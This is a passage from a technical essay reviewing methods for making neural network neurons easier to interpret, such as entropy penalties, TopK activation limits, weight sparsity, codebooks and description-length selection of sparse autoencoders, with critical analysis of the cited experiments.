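The filter loss requires more than one concept per filter, because it also ties each filter to a single category. Many useful features, such as fur or wheels, belong to several categories, and Zhang and colleagues leave filters for shared parts to future work. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured what happens to accuracy when training makes units respond more or less exclusively to one class. A unit here is a whole filter, and its selectivity index is

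SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The training loss includes −α times the average index, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting.

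Penalizing selectivity improved accuracy in a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. With α = −1, the average selectivity index fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. On CIFAR10, an easier data set with ten classes, a similar network could lose more than half of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy.

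Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive α tested caused a significant drop, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

A network could respond to the penalty by moving selectivity from individual units into combinations of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the other layers, therefore, the penalty did more than move selectivity from units into linear combinations.

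These experiments are much better controlled than most of those on language models, but they did not test whether people could understand the units. A unit that detects fur is easy to describe but has a low index because it responds to cats, dogs and bears. The index can also be high for a unit with two unrelated meanings. A unit with an average activation of 1 for airplanes, 1 for frogs, and 0 for the other eight CIFAR10 classes has a μ_rest of 1/9 and an index of 0.8, far above the network average. Its context entropy of 1 bit shows the second meaning more clearly.

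I think the main lesson for language models is that the categories should match the features a network needs. Otherwise, a penalty can reduce accuracy by breaking up features that were already easy to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos caution that they tested only image classifiers.

### A language model trained on children's stories

*Training for Interpretability*, a self-published essay, comes closest to directly testing a context-entropy penalty in a language model. It reports on a GPT-2-style model with six layers and about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, computer-generated children's stories. Every version of the model was trained for 50,000 steps with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size.

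The author tried two penalties intended to reduce superposition, one on context entropy (which the essay calls an anti-polysemanticity penalty) and one on correlations between neurons' activations. The author also tried two ways of making activations sparse. L1 regularization penalizes the total size of the activations. TopK sets a hard limit, keeping only the most active neurons for each input and setting the rest to zero. *TopK Language Models* (2025) applies TopK to a 24-layer model.

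The table shows the main results. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction loss, so lower is better. The polysemanticity score is the entropy of a neuron's activity across categories of context. For the last column, the author looked at the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 20 randomly chosen neurons and judged whether each neuron was monosemantic.

| Training | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity score | Neurons rated monosemantic |
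|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 |
| Context-entropy penalty, λ = 0.001 | about 20.3 | −20% | 7 of 20 |
| Decorrelation penalty, λ = 0.01 | about 21.3 | +15% | 4 of 20 |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | about 22.8 | −5% | not reported |
| TopK, 10% of neurons active | about 20.5 | −30% | 9 of 20 |

At this setting, the context-entropy penalty raised perplexity only slightly, from 19.8 to 20.3, which is an increase in loss of 0.025 nats. Raising λ to 0.01 made prediction considerably worse without a proportionate improvement in the score. At λ = 0.1, the model largely collapsed and the score got worse.

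That last result is odd, because a larger penalty weight should never increase the penalized quantity if training finds the best model for each weight. Suppose model A has the lowest total loss at a small weight λ₁ and model B has the lowest at a larger weight λ₂. With L for prediction loss and H for context entropy,

L_A + λ₁H_A ≤ L_B + λ₁H_B and L_B + λ₂H_B ≤ L_A + λ₂H_A.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(H_B − H_A) ≤ 0, so H_B cannot be greater than H_A. Either training at λ = 0.1 failed to find a good solution, or the penalty differed from the score, for example because training computed it on small batches. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of what a strong penalty would do if training worked properly.

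L1 regularization reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, but the remaining neurons were hardly more specialized. The author suggests that the penalty mostly made activations smaller, which the next layer can undo by enlarging its weights.

TopK had the best results, but about 35% of its neurons never activated on the validation texts. The author doesn't explain how these dead neurons are counted in the polysemanticity score. If they count as having zero entropy, they would lower the average by about 35% even if every other neuron stayed the same, which is more than the reported 30%. If the author excluded them, the improvement is more meaningful. Publishing the average for active neurons alone would show whether those neurons improved.

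### Decorrelated neurons can still mix concepts

The decorrelation penalty reduced correlations between neurons by about 40%, as intended. In an earlier essay, *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, the same author had expected such a penalty to reduce superposition directly. Instead, the polysemanticity score rose by about 15%.

The author's explanation is that two neurons can be uncorrelated while each responds to an arbitrary mixture, such as mammals and verbs for one and birds and adjectives for the other. That explains why decorrelation doesn't necessarily help, but not why it would make neurons less specialized.

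Correlations between the concepts could explain the increase. In the earlier example, "past tense" and "narrative" each applied to half of all texts and agreed 90% of the time, so neurons for the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8. If one neuron instead responds to the sum of the two concepts and the other to their difference, the correlation is zero, because the concepts have the same variance. The penalty therefore favors two neurons that each mix both concepts over two that represent one each. Such correlations are common in stories, but nobody has checked whether they caused the increase in this model.

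Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reach a more favorable conclusion about decorrelation. They added a decorrelation penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On a test of avoiding toxic text, Llama 2 7B scored 44% with ordinary DPO and 56% with the penalty. The penalty improved on ordinary DPO in all nine combinations of model and data set, though in one case by only one point.

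However, their measure of monosemanticity is one minus the cosine similarity between activations for different inputs. The TinyStories penalty compares different neurons instead. Suppose a text about cats produces the activations (1, 1) and a text about trains produces (1, −1). These activations have a cosine similarity of zero, but both neurons respond to both topics. Like matrix-based entropy, the measure doesn't change when the activations are rotated, so it can't show whether each neuron responds to its own concept.

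Yan and colleagues also looked at which words the most prominent neurons promote. In the model trained on the toxicity data, neurons in the last layer promoted words such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured", while those in the first layer promoted mostly meaningless fragments. This shows a difference between layers, but Yan and colleagues don't report the same analysis for a model trained without the penalty. The better answers could come from more varied representations rather than more specialized neurons.

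Their paper is partly a reply to *Learning from Emergence*, in which Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) argue that training should suppress monosemantic neurons because larger models seem to rely on them less. When they switched off a neuron that responds to French, the loss on French text increased less in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model than in a 70-million-parameter one. But the larger model may have had other neurons that represented French.

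Wang and colleagues identify monosemantic neurons by the squared distance of an activation from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance. If a neuron outputs 1 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest, this measure is 99 whenever the neuron fires, whether the 1% is entirely French or an equal mixture of French, computer code and poetry. The measure detects rare activity, which may be common among monosemantic neurons but does not make a neuron monosemantic.

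*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, describes whether to encourage or inhibit monosemanticity as unsettled. The two sides measure different proxies for monosemanticity, neither of which depends on how many concepts a neuron responds to, so their results may not conflict.

### When the penalized quantity is also the score

The context-entropy penalty and the polysemanticity score in *Training for Interpretability* measure essentially the same thing, so the 20% reduction mainly shows that the optimizer worked. The score is more informative for TopK and decorrelation because neither method optimizes it directly.

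A model can also lower context entropy without making a neuron respond to fewer concepts. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1 for animals and 1 for colors, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If training raises the animal activation to 9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, but the neuron responds to colors as strongly as before.

A neuron can also have low entropy while responding to unrelated concepts if the categories are broad. For example, a neuron that responds only to dogs, bicycles and birthdays has zero entropy if all three belong to a category called "nouns". The write-up of the TinyStories experiment gives animals, verbs and colors as examples of contexts, but doesn't include a full list or explain how the labels were assigned. Inspecting individual neurons suggested that the penalty made them specialize in broad categories rather than single concepts, as we would expect if the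 labeled categories were coarse.

Some neurons with high context entropy are easy to describe. For example, a neuron may respond to the word "bat" whether it means an animal or sports equipment. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that such responses to word forms inflate polysemanticity scores. Correcting for them reclassified between 6.5% and 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that the uncorrected score had labeled polysemantic, depending on the layers included. A penalty without this correction would push a model to split up neurons that a person could describe with one word.

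The manual check of 20 neurons per model is closer to an independent measure, but the sample is far too small. The context-entropy penalty produced seven monosemantic neurons and ordinary training produced five. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 73% of the time (Fisher's exact test). TopK produced nine, and a difference from ordinary training at least that large would still occur about 32% of the time. Detecting a true difference between rates of 25% and 35% with 80% probability would require about 330 neurons per model.

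The author also rated the neurons personally and doesn't report hiding which model each one came from. Looking only at the ten most activating texts can miss a neuron's rarer meanings. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a GPT-2 neuron whose strongly activating texts show its main behavior almost 50 times as often as its secondary one. Ten random draws from those texts would miss the secondary behavior about 82% of the time.

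Foote also proposes a penalty that needs no predefined categories. It multiplies each entry of a neuron's input by the corresponding weight, then compares the resulting vectors across inputs. Suppose a neuron's weights are (1, 1) and two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both inputs produce the same activation, but their product vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so the neuron activates for two different reasons. The penalty increases when a neuron's current product vector differs from the running average of its product vectors.

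Foote tested this penalty in a sparse autoencoder for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Foote reports more monosemantic neurons and fewer dead ones, but reconstruction error rose from 0.33 to 0.55, and the share of active neurons rose from 2.4% to 9.1%. Replacing the classifier's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary autoencoder. Foote applied the penalty to the autoencoder rather than the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could make a language model's own neurons easier to interpret.

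The TinyStories study also trained sparse autoencoders on the finished language models as an outside check. With the context-entropy penalty, the autoencoder needed only modestly fewer active features. With TopK, it needed fewer active features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Autoencoders with fewer active features usually reconstruct less accurately, so a fair comparison would hold the number of active features fixed. Neither measure shows whether a person can understand the features.

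A better test would predict each neuron's behavior from a description of it, as Bai and Ma did. *Sparse Transformer* uses a version in which a language model classifies 20 unseen examples, half of which activate the neuron. It scores 100 neurons per model and includes an ordinary model with the same validation loss. Applying this test to several training runs of each TinyStories model would address most of the problems with the existing evidence.

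Each TinyStories result comes from a single training run, and the author tried only two or three penalty weights per method. The author presents the work as a proof of concept, and it has not been peer-reviewed. Nobody appears to have published a larger or peer-reviewed test of a context-entropy penalty on a language model, though one may exist under another name.

The much larger experiments with Steerling-8B's concept module have a similar problem, since the training losses reward most of what the researchers measured. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also compares the effects of model size and the amount of training data. Detecting labeled concepts and keeping them separate from unlabeled ones improved mainly with model size. The match between a concept's name and the words its vector promotes improved mainly with more data, so a larger model can do better on the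 trained measures without an equal improvement in how well its concepts match their names.

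## Hard limits instead of a penalty: few active neurons, sparse weights and discrete codes

With a penalty, the model can keep its entropy high if that improves prediction enough, and the penalty weight λ determines how much improvement is enough. A hard limit applies however much exceeding it would improve prediction. In the TinyStories experiment, for example, the TopK model could keep only a tenth of its neurons active.

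Suppose five neurons would lower the loss on a token by 0.50, 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. If each active neuron adds a penalty of 0.05, the total loss is lowest with the first three active. If each adds 0.005, it is lowest with all five. With a hard limit of two instead of a penalty, only the first two stay active, and there is no penalty weight λ to tune. Researchers still have to choose the limit, and using fewer neurons than it allows does not reduce the loss, even on a token where one would be enough.

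A limit also blocks a common shortcut. Halving every activation halves an L1 penalty, but it doesn't change which activations are largest.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used a toy language task to compare a penalty with a hard limit. Both were meant to make most of a model's weights (the numbers on the connections between neurons) zero. The penalized model often set all its weights to zero and stopped learning, so they capped the reward for sparsity. Even then, its loss was slightly higher than that of the model with a hard limit at every level of sparsity.

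### What the limit caps

If exactly two of four neurons can be active, there are 6 possible on/off patterns instead of 16. With k active neurons out of n, there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) patterns. For 64 active neurons out of 1,024, this is about 2³⁴¹, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ without a limit. The joint entropy of the on/off pattern therefore cannot exceed about 341 bits.

That cap is too high to force the model to merge different contexts. A training set of 20 billion tokens contains at most 20 billion different contexts, and 35 bits are enough to distinguish them all. Even 8 active neurons out of 1,024 allow about 2⁶⁵ patterns.

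The limit has a much stronger effect on per-neuron entropy. If a sixteenth of the neurons are active at a time, each neuron is active a sixteenth of the time on average, and the mean on/off entropy per neuron is at most 0.337 bits instead of 1. Like Barlow's codes, TopK can therefore keep the total information high while making individual neurons more predictable. The limit also depends on the choice of axes, as CRATE's sparsity term does.

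These figures leave out the strength of the activations. If each of the 64 active neurons can take 256 distinguishable values, the strengths can carry another 512 bits. With exact real numbers there is no limit, because one neuron that is always active could take a different value for every context. The on/off pattern would then have zero entropy, even though that neuron carried all the information about the context.

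### TopK language models

*TopK Language Models* applies the limit to models based on the Llama architecture, with 8, 16 or 24 layers and a width of 1,024 or 2,048. Each limited layer keeps the 64 largest entries of its hidden state, the vector it passes to the next layer, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two, (3, −1, 0.5, 2) would become (3, 0, 0, 2). The limit takes effect gradually over the first 20% of training.

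The last two layers have no limit. In an 8-layer model, leaving them dense lowered perplexity from 19.4 to 16.1. This matters for interpretation because the model can still mix concepts freely in them, just before it makes its prediction.

The paper computes two entropies for each neuron, meaning each entry of the hidden state. Context entropy measures how evenly the neuron's activity is spread over kinds of context, and token entropy measures how evenly it is spread over the tokens in the vocabulary. In the 24-layer dense models, token entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, dropped sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rose to 8 or 9 near the output. In the TopK models, token entropy stayed between 6 and 7 until the two dense layers, where it jumped.

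Much of this reduction could come from the limit on active neurons alone, even if the tokens each neuron responds to are unrelated. If each neuron responded evenly to a random sixteenth of the vocabulary, its token entropy would be log 16 (2.8 nats, or 4 bits) lower than that of a neuron responding evenly to every token. That is at least roughly the size of the drop observed in the early layers. The same arithmetic could explain why the wider TopK model had even lower entropy, since only one in 32 of its neurons can be active.

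The formula has two further problems. As printed, it divides a neuron's total activation on a token by the length of the corpus instead of the number of times the token occurs. If "the" makes up 90% of a text and "whale" 10%, a neuron with the same activation everywhere gets shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.469 bits instead of 1 bit. The shares also have to be nonnegative, but the values in a dense model's hidden state can be negative.

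Semantic entropy is supposed to show whether the tokens that activate a neuron belong together:

1. Select the tokens whose average activation exceeds a threshold.
2. Compute the cosine between the embedding vectors of each pair of selected tokens.
3. Sort the cosines into 1,000 bins, giving more weight to pairs of common tokens.
4. Take the entropy of the resulting histogram.

The entropy of the similarity histogram was 4.3 to 4.4 bits in the dense model and 3.0 to 3.7 in the TopK models. But this entropy measures how varied the similarities are, not how high they are. Suppose a neuron responds to "work", "job" and "labor", whose pairwise cosines are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Ignoring each token's similarity to itself, the three values fall into three bins, and the entropy is 1.58 bits if the tokens are equally common. If another neuron responds to "whale", "seven" and "between", and all three cosines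 are 0.02, the entropy is zero, so the incoherent neuron gets the better score. The example is idealized, but unrelated vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to have cosines clustered near zero.

A steering experiment gives some evidence that doesn't depend on either entropy. The researchers picked neurons with low semantic entropy, named them after their most activating tokens, and added a constant to one neuron at a time while the model continued "Once upon a time". Raising a "science" neuron produced a passage about scientists, and raising a "number" neuron produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. In these examples, the neurons affected the output in ways that matched their names. However, the examples were selected, and the paper does not report the same test on a dense model.

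TopK models have a practical advantage over sparse autoencoders trained separately at each checkpoint, because each neuron keeps the same position throughout training. The researchers followed one neuron that responds to "work". In the first 1,000 steps it responded only in the lower layers, and later it responded at the same position in almost every layer.

The cost in prediction was substantial. The table compares the 24-layer models.

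| Measure | Dense, width 1,024 | TopK, width 1,024 | Dense, width 2,048 | TopK, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training corpus | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 15.99 | 25.93 | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 56.3% | 30.5% | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 32.1% | 26.0% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA (final word of a passage) | 31.6% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 35.1% |
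| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 48.9% | 49.6% | 53.2% | 52.3% |

*TopK Language Models* describes the accuracies as largely on par. That is fair for WinoGrande, but all four models scored close to chance on its two-option questions. On ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%, the TopK models lost most of their accuracy above that level.

A TopK model twice as wide as the dense one had about the same perplexity on the training corpus, 11.63 against 11.76. But it was much worse on WikiText and ARC-Easy, so the TopK limit may hurt more on text unlike the training data. The accuracies need checking, because the paper's appendix lists identical scores on all six benchmarks for some models with different settings.

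Results in the appendix also suggest that sparsity itself did not cause most of the increase in perplexity. In the 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity was 14.67 without a limit on active neurons, 15.81 with 512 active and 16.13 with 64. Almost 80% of the increase was therefore already present when half of the neurons could be active. Another part of the modified layer, such as its activation function, might explain that portion.

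### Features that move out of sight

The entropies in *TopK Language Models* describe hidden states, so they don't show whether mixed concepts moved into the neurons inside each layer's feed-forward block. An earlier experiment at Anthropic gives reason to worry that this can happen.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the feed-forward blocks with

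SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

This is a soft competition between neurons, not a fixed limit. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but turns (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron loses only about 5% of its strength, while one spread evenly over four loses three quarters. Training should therefore favor features that have their own neurons.

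To test this, evaluators rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They read text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the ordinary models to about 60% in the modified ones. In the largest pair, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 33% for the ordinary model and 42% for the modified one, a difference that chance could easily produce with 60 neurons per model.

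With the new activation function alone, the models predicted only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this drop in performance by adding LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. LayerNorm maps both (3, 1, 3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) to (1, −1, 1, −1). It can therefore restore features spread across many neurons after the activation function has suppressed them.

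Some evidence suggests this happened. One researcher sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but its result is consistent with the return of the lost performance. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model has two groups of features. Features in the first group have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present, while those in the second remain spread over many neurons and affect the output mainly when the first group is absent.

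Someone who looks only at strong activations would miss the spread-out features. This made the team more pessimistic about its measure after publication, especially for architectures that push strong activations to have one meaning. TopK sets weak activations to zero, so the hidden state cannot carry features in them. Features could still be encoded in the strengths of the active neurons or in parts of the model without a limit.

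### Sparse weights and small circuits

One way to find hidden features is to switch off everything that an explanation leaves out and see whether the model still works. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, did this with transformers in which most weights are zero. If a neuron has only a few connections, concepts can spread over many neurons less easily, and a person has fewer connections to trace.

After each step, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This limit tightens over roughly the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. A milder limit on activations keeps a quarter of them at each point where it is applied. The models were trained on Python code.

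They built 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with a loss of 0.15. A circuit is a set of neurons and other channels, with the connections between them. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. If the loss is in nats, the circuit gives the right answer a geometric mean probability of about 86%.

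The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same prediction loss on the training distribution. Matching the loss avoids a weakness of the TopK experiments, which compared a weaker model with a stronger one.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

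Gao and colleagues checked such circuits in three ways. The circuit could still do the task when they froze everything else, so it was sufficient. Performance dropped sharply when they froze only the circuit, so it was also necessary. Third, they used their explanation of a circuit to predict a failure. One model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100, so the model should get the depth wrong in long lists. It made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

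The last result is the most convincing, because the researchers predicted behavior on new inputs from a description of the mechanism. However, they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the task uses only 9 of the components' 41 connections to the rest of the network. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

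Freezing a node at its average activation is also a lenient test. A stricter test would replace the activation with values from random inputs, and the team found this much harder to pass in early experiments.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, because graphics processors work efficiently on solid blocks of numbers and scattered nonzero weights waste most of their capacity. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved prediction and made circuits smaller, but the team has not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. To partly avoid the extra computation, it trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the "quote type" channel in one sparse model and mapping that change to the dense model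 made the dense model much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. This result is preliminary and comes from two tasks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights in one of these coding models, in a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70M as a dense control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. The fraction among nonzero weights is the informative one, because when only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 99.9% of the weights count as interpretable even if none of the nonzero ones can be explained.

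These experiments restrict a model's connections rather than lower a chosen entropy, so they support entropy penalties only indirectly. But they suggest that limiting how a model computes can make it easier to understand, even when much of the information in its activations still depends on how strong they are. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every activation in a circuit with one of two values. This often worked, but some nodes needed more than two. One node in the bracket circuit, for example, has three meaningful levels, for tokens outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

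### Codebooks

Codebook features discard the strength of an activation. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, replace an activation vector with the sum of the k most similar vectors, called codes, from a learned list. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and k is 1. The activations (0.9, 0.2) and (5, 1) both become (1, 0), despite their different lengths. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, the output has at most 10,000 possible values, so it carries at most 13.3 bits, however precise the original activations were.

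With discrete codes, a person inspects when the model selects a particular code, rather than what a neuron responds to. Rotating the activations and codes together doesn't change which code the model selects, so concepts don't have to line up with neurons.

The team added codebooks to pretrained models and trained the models further on the prediction loss, plus a second loss that kept the codes close to the activations they replaced. Residual connections bypass each codebook, but the codebook still adds only codes from its finite list.

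The researchers' clearest test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Each state can lead to 10 others, and the model receives only the digits of the state numbers. The researchers knew the true state at every step, so they could check the codes against it. When a code for a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best neurons, with thresholds set to detect the same share of cases, the figure was 70.5%. Replacing the codes in the feed-forward layers with those for another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to what would follow that other state.

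This is stronger evidence than a low entropy score, because the states are known and the intervention shows that the model uses the codes. But only 64% of the transitions the tested model generated were valid, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks. Letting each codebook select 128 codes from a list of 20,000 raised this to 96%, but the precision figures come from the model that scored 64%.

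Codebooks also made the model considerably worse at predicting real text. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and got a loss of 2.41 without codebooks and 2.74 with codebooks on the attention heads and k = 8. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had about the same loss, 2.72. Raising k to 64 lowered the loss of the codebook model to 2.55. They found codes for concepts such as months of the year and negative emotions, and could steer the model toward a topic by activating the matching codes.

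### Letting people choose the level of entropy

A codebook limits how many codes a model can use, but the model may use fewer. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) combined a codebook with an entropy penalty to vary how many codes the model used. They worked with image classifiers, not language models.

The encoder turns an image into a vector h and picks a code c at random, with probability proportional to exp(−‖h − c‖²). Training rewards correct classification and good reconstruction, and adds a penalty of λ times the entropy of the code choice. As the main formula is written, this entropy measures the uncertainty about the code for a single image, not the variety of codes across all images. If each of two images always gets its own code, the penalty is zero even though the codes carry information.

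In practice, raising λ still reduced the number of codes in use, possibly because the entropy depends on the distances between codes. If h lies exactly on one code and another is 1 unit away, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the entropy is 0.84 bits. If the second code is 3 units away, the entropy is only 0.002 bits. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving codes apart or by merging neighbors.

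Peng and colleagues first trained each encoder on detailed categories, such as ten types of clothing or 1,010 species, and then raised λ step by step until the codes carried no useful information. They saved encoders along the way and trained a new classifier on each one's codes, using a few labeled examples of broader categories.

The best level of entropy depended on the task and the number of examples per class. With one example per class, an intermediate level worked best for sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other items. Accuracy peaked at about 70%, compared with 40% for a β-VAE. At high entropy the encoder used several codes for the same kind of item, so one example didn't cover them all. At very low entropy it gave dresses the same code as shirts and coats, although the task put them in different groups. An intermediate level also worked best for separating living from nonliving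 things, but when sorting the same images into 20 categories, every reduction in entropy lowered accuracy. With 50 examples per class, the encoders with the highest entropy were close to the best on the broad tasks as well.

The right amount of compression therefore depends on which distinctions a task needs and how many labels are available. A language model has to support many different tasks, so a single penalty weight could easily be too high for some and too low for others.

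The team also asked people to choose a level by picking which of four versions of the clothing encoder was best suited to sorting clothes into the three broad groups. Of the 20 people who saw pictures of the codes, 55% chose correctly, compared with 10% of another 20 who saw only reconstruction errors. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The pictures evidently helped people understand how the encoder divided up the images.

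The main comparison depends on only one question, because in the other two the most detailed encoder was the right answer and most people chose it regardless of what they saw. Pictures from a different kind of discrete encoder did not help people do better than chance, so discrete codes are not necessarily easy to understand. A code for clothing is also easy to show with one picture, whereas a code in a language model would need a set of example texts, and people would have to work out what those texts have in common.

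## Choosing sparse autoencoders by description length

Researchers can also use an entropy criterion to choose between explanations of a language model's activations, without changing the model. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A wider dictionary usually lets an SAE reconstruct an activation vector from fewer features, so selecting for sparsity alone leads to extremely wide SAEs with very specific features. They suggest comparing SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well and choosing the one with the shortest description length, the number of bits needed to transmit its features.

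### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to send a layer's activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, we only need to send the active features. Naming one feature in a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, and giving its strength takes another B bits. If L₀ features are active on average, the description length is at most about

L₀ · (B + log₂ D).

One published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 has 25,000 features, with an average of 65 active per token. With 7 bits for each active feature's value and 14.6 bits to identify the feature, the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

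Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, but it may be more than slightly unfair. According to rate-distortion theory, an ideal code that can lose 7% of the variance needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits per activation, which is 1,473 bits for all 768. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the formula includes bits for the order of the 65 features, which doesn't matter. Without those bits, the figure falls to about 1,103. Both totals are upper bounds, so the SAE may still give the shorter description, but probably not by a factor of nearly four.

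The sparsest possible SAE has a separate dictionary entry for every activation vector, so only one feature is active for each vector. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAEs in this example read 128 tokens at a time. Identifying one of the 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts takes 1,999 bits, so the formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. *Interpretability as Compression* reports 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, so it seems to multiply the two terms instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the sparsest SAE still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but fewer than the raw activations.

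Even this depends on counting texts that nobody will ever write. If the dictionary only has to cover a data set of a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits, and the sparsest SAE would seem to give by far the shortest description if the dictionary didn't also have to be sent. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000-feature dictionary takes 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token when spread over the data set. A dictionary with a billion entries takes 5,376 bits per token, as many as the raw activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition but leave it out of these calculations, because its size doesn't normally grow with the data as it does in this extreme case.

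For ordinary SAEs, the formula adds one bit per active feature when the dictionary size doubles. In the GPT-2 example, doubling the dictionary therefore shortens the description only if the number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer.

### What the criterion selects

A short description can be unreadable, like the bytes of a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require what they call independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations. They consider an ordinary SAE compatible with this because its decoder adds up one vector per feature. But a decoder whose features each mix several concepts can do the same, so this requirement doesn't guarantee that a person can name the features.

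Their selection procedure has five steps:

1. Set a maximum reconstruction error.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity that stay within it.
3. Round the feature activations as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Calculate the entropy of each feature's rounded values, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

The total in step 4 is the sum of individual entropies that Barlow's minimum-entropy codes minimize, with an error limit to preserve the information.

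Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full procedure only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs directly on the images to reach a mean squared error of 0.015, and used about 5 bits for each nonzero activation. The SAEs with many active features learned small fragments and points, while those with very few learned near-copies of whole digits from the training images. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

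Strokes seem the most natural parts of a digit, so this result favors the criterion. However, the judgment comes from looking at samples of the features. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not ask people to rate the features or predict when they would be active. The GPT-2 example is only a calculation of size.

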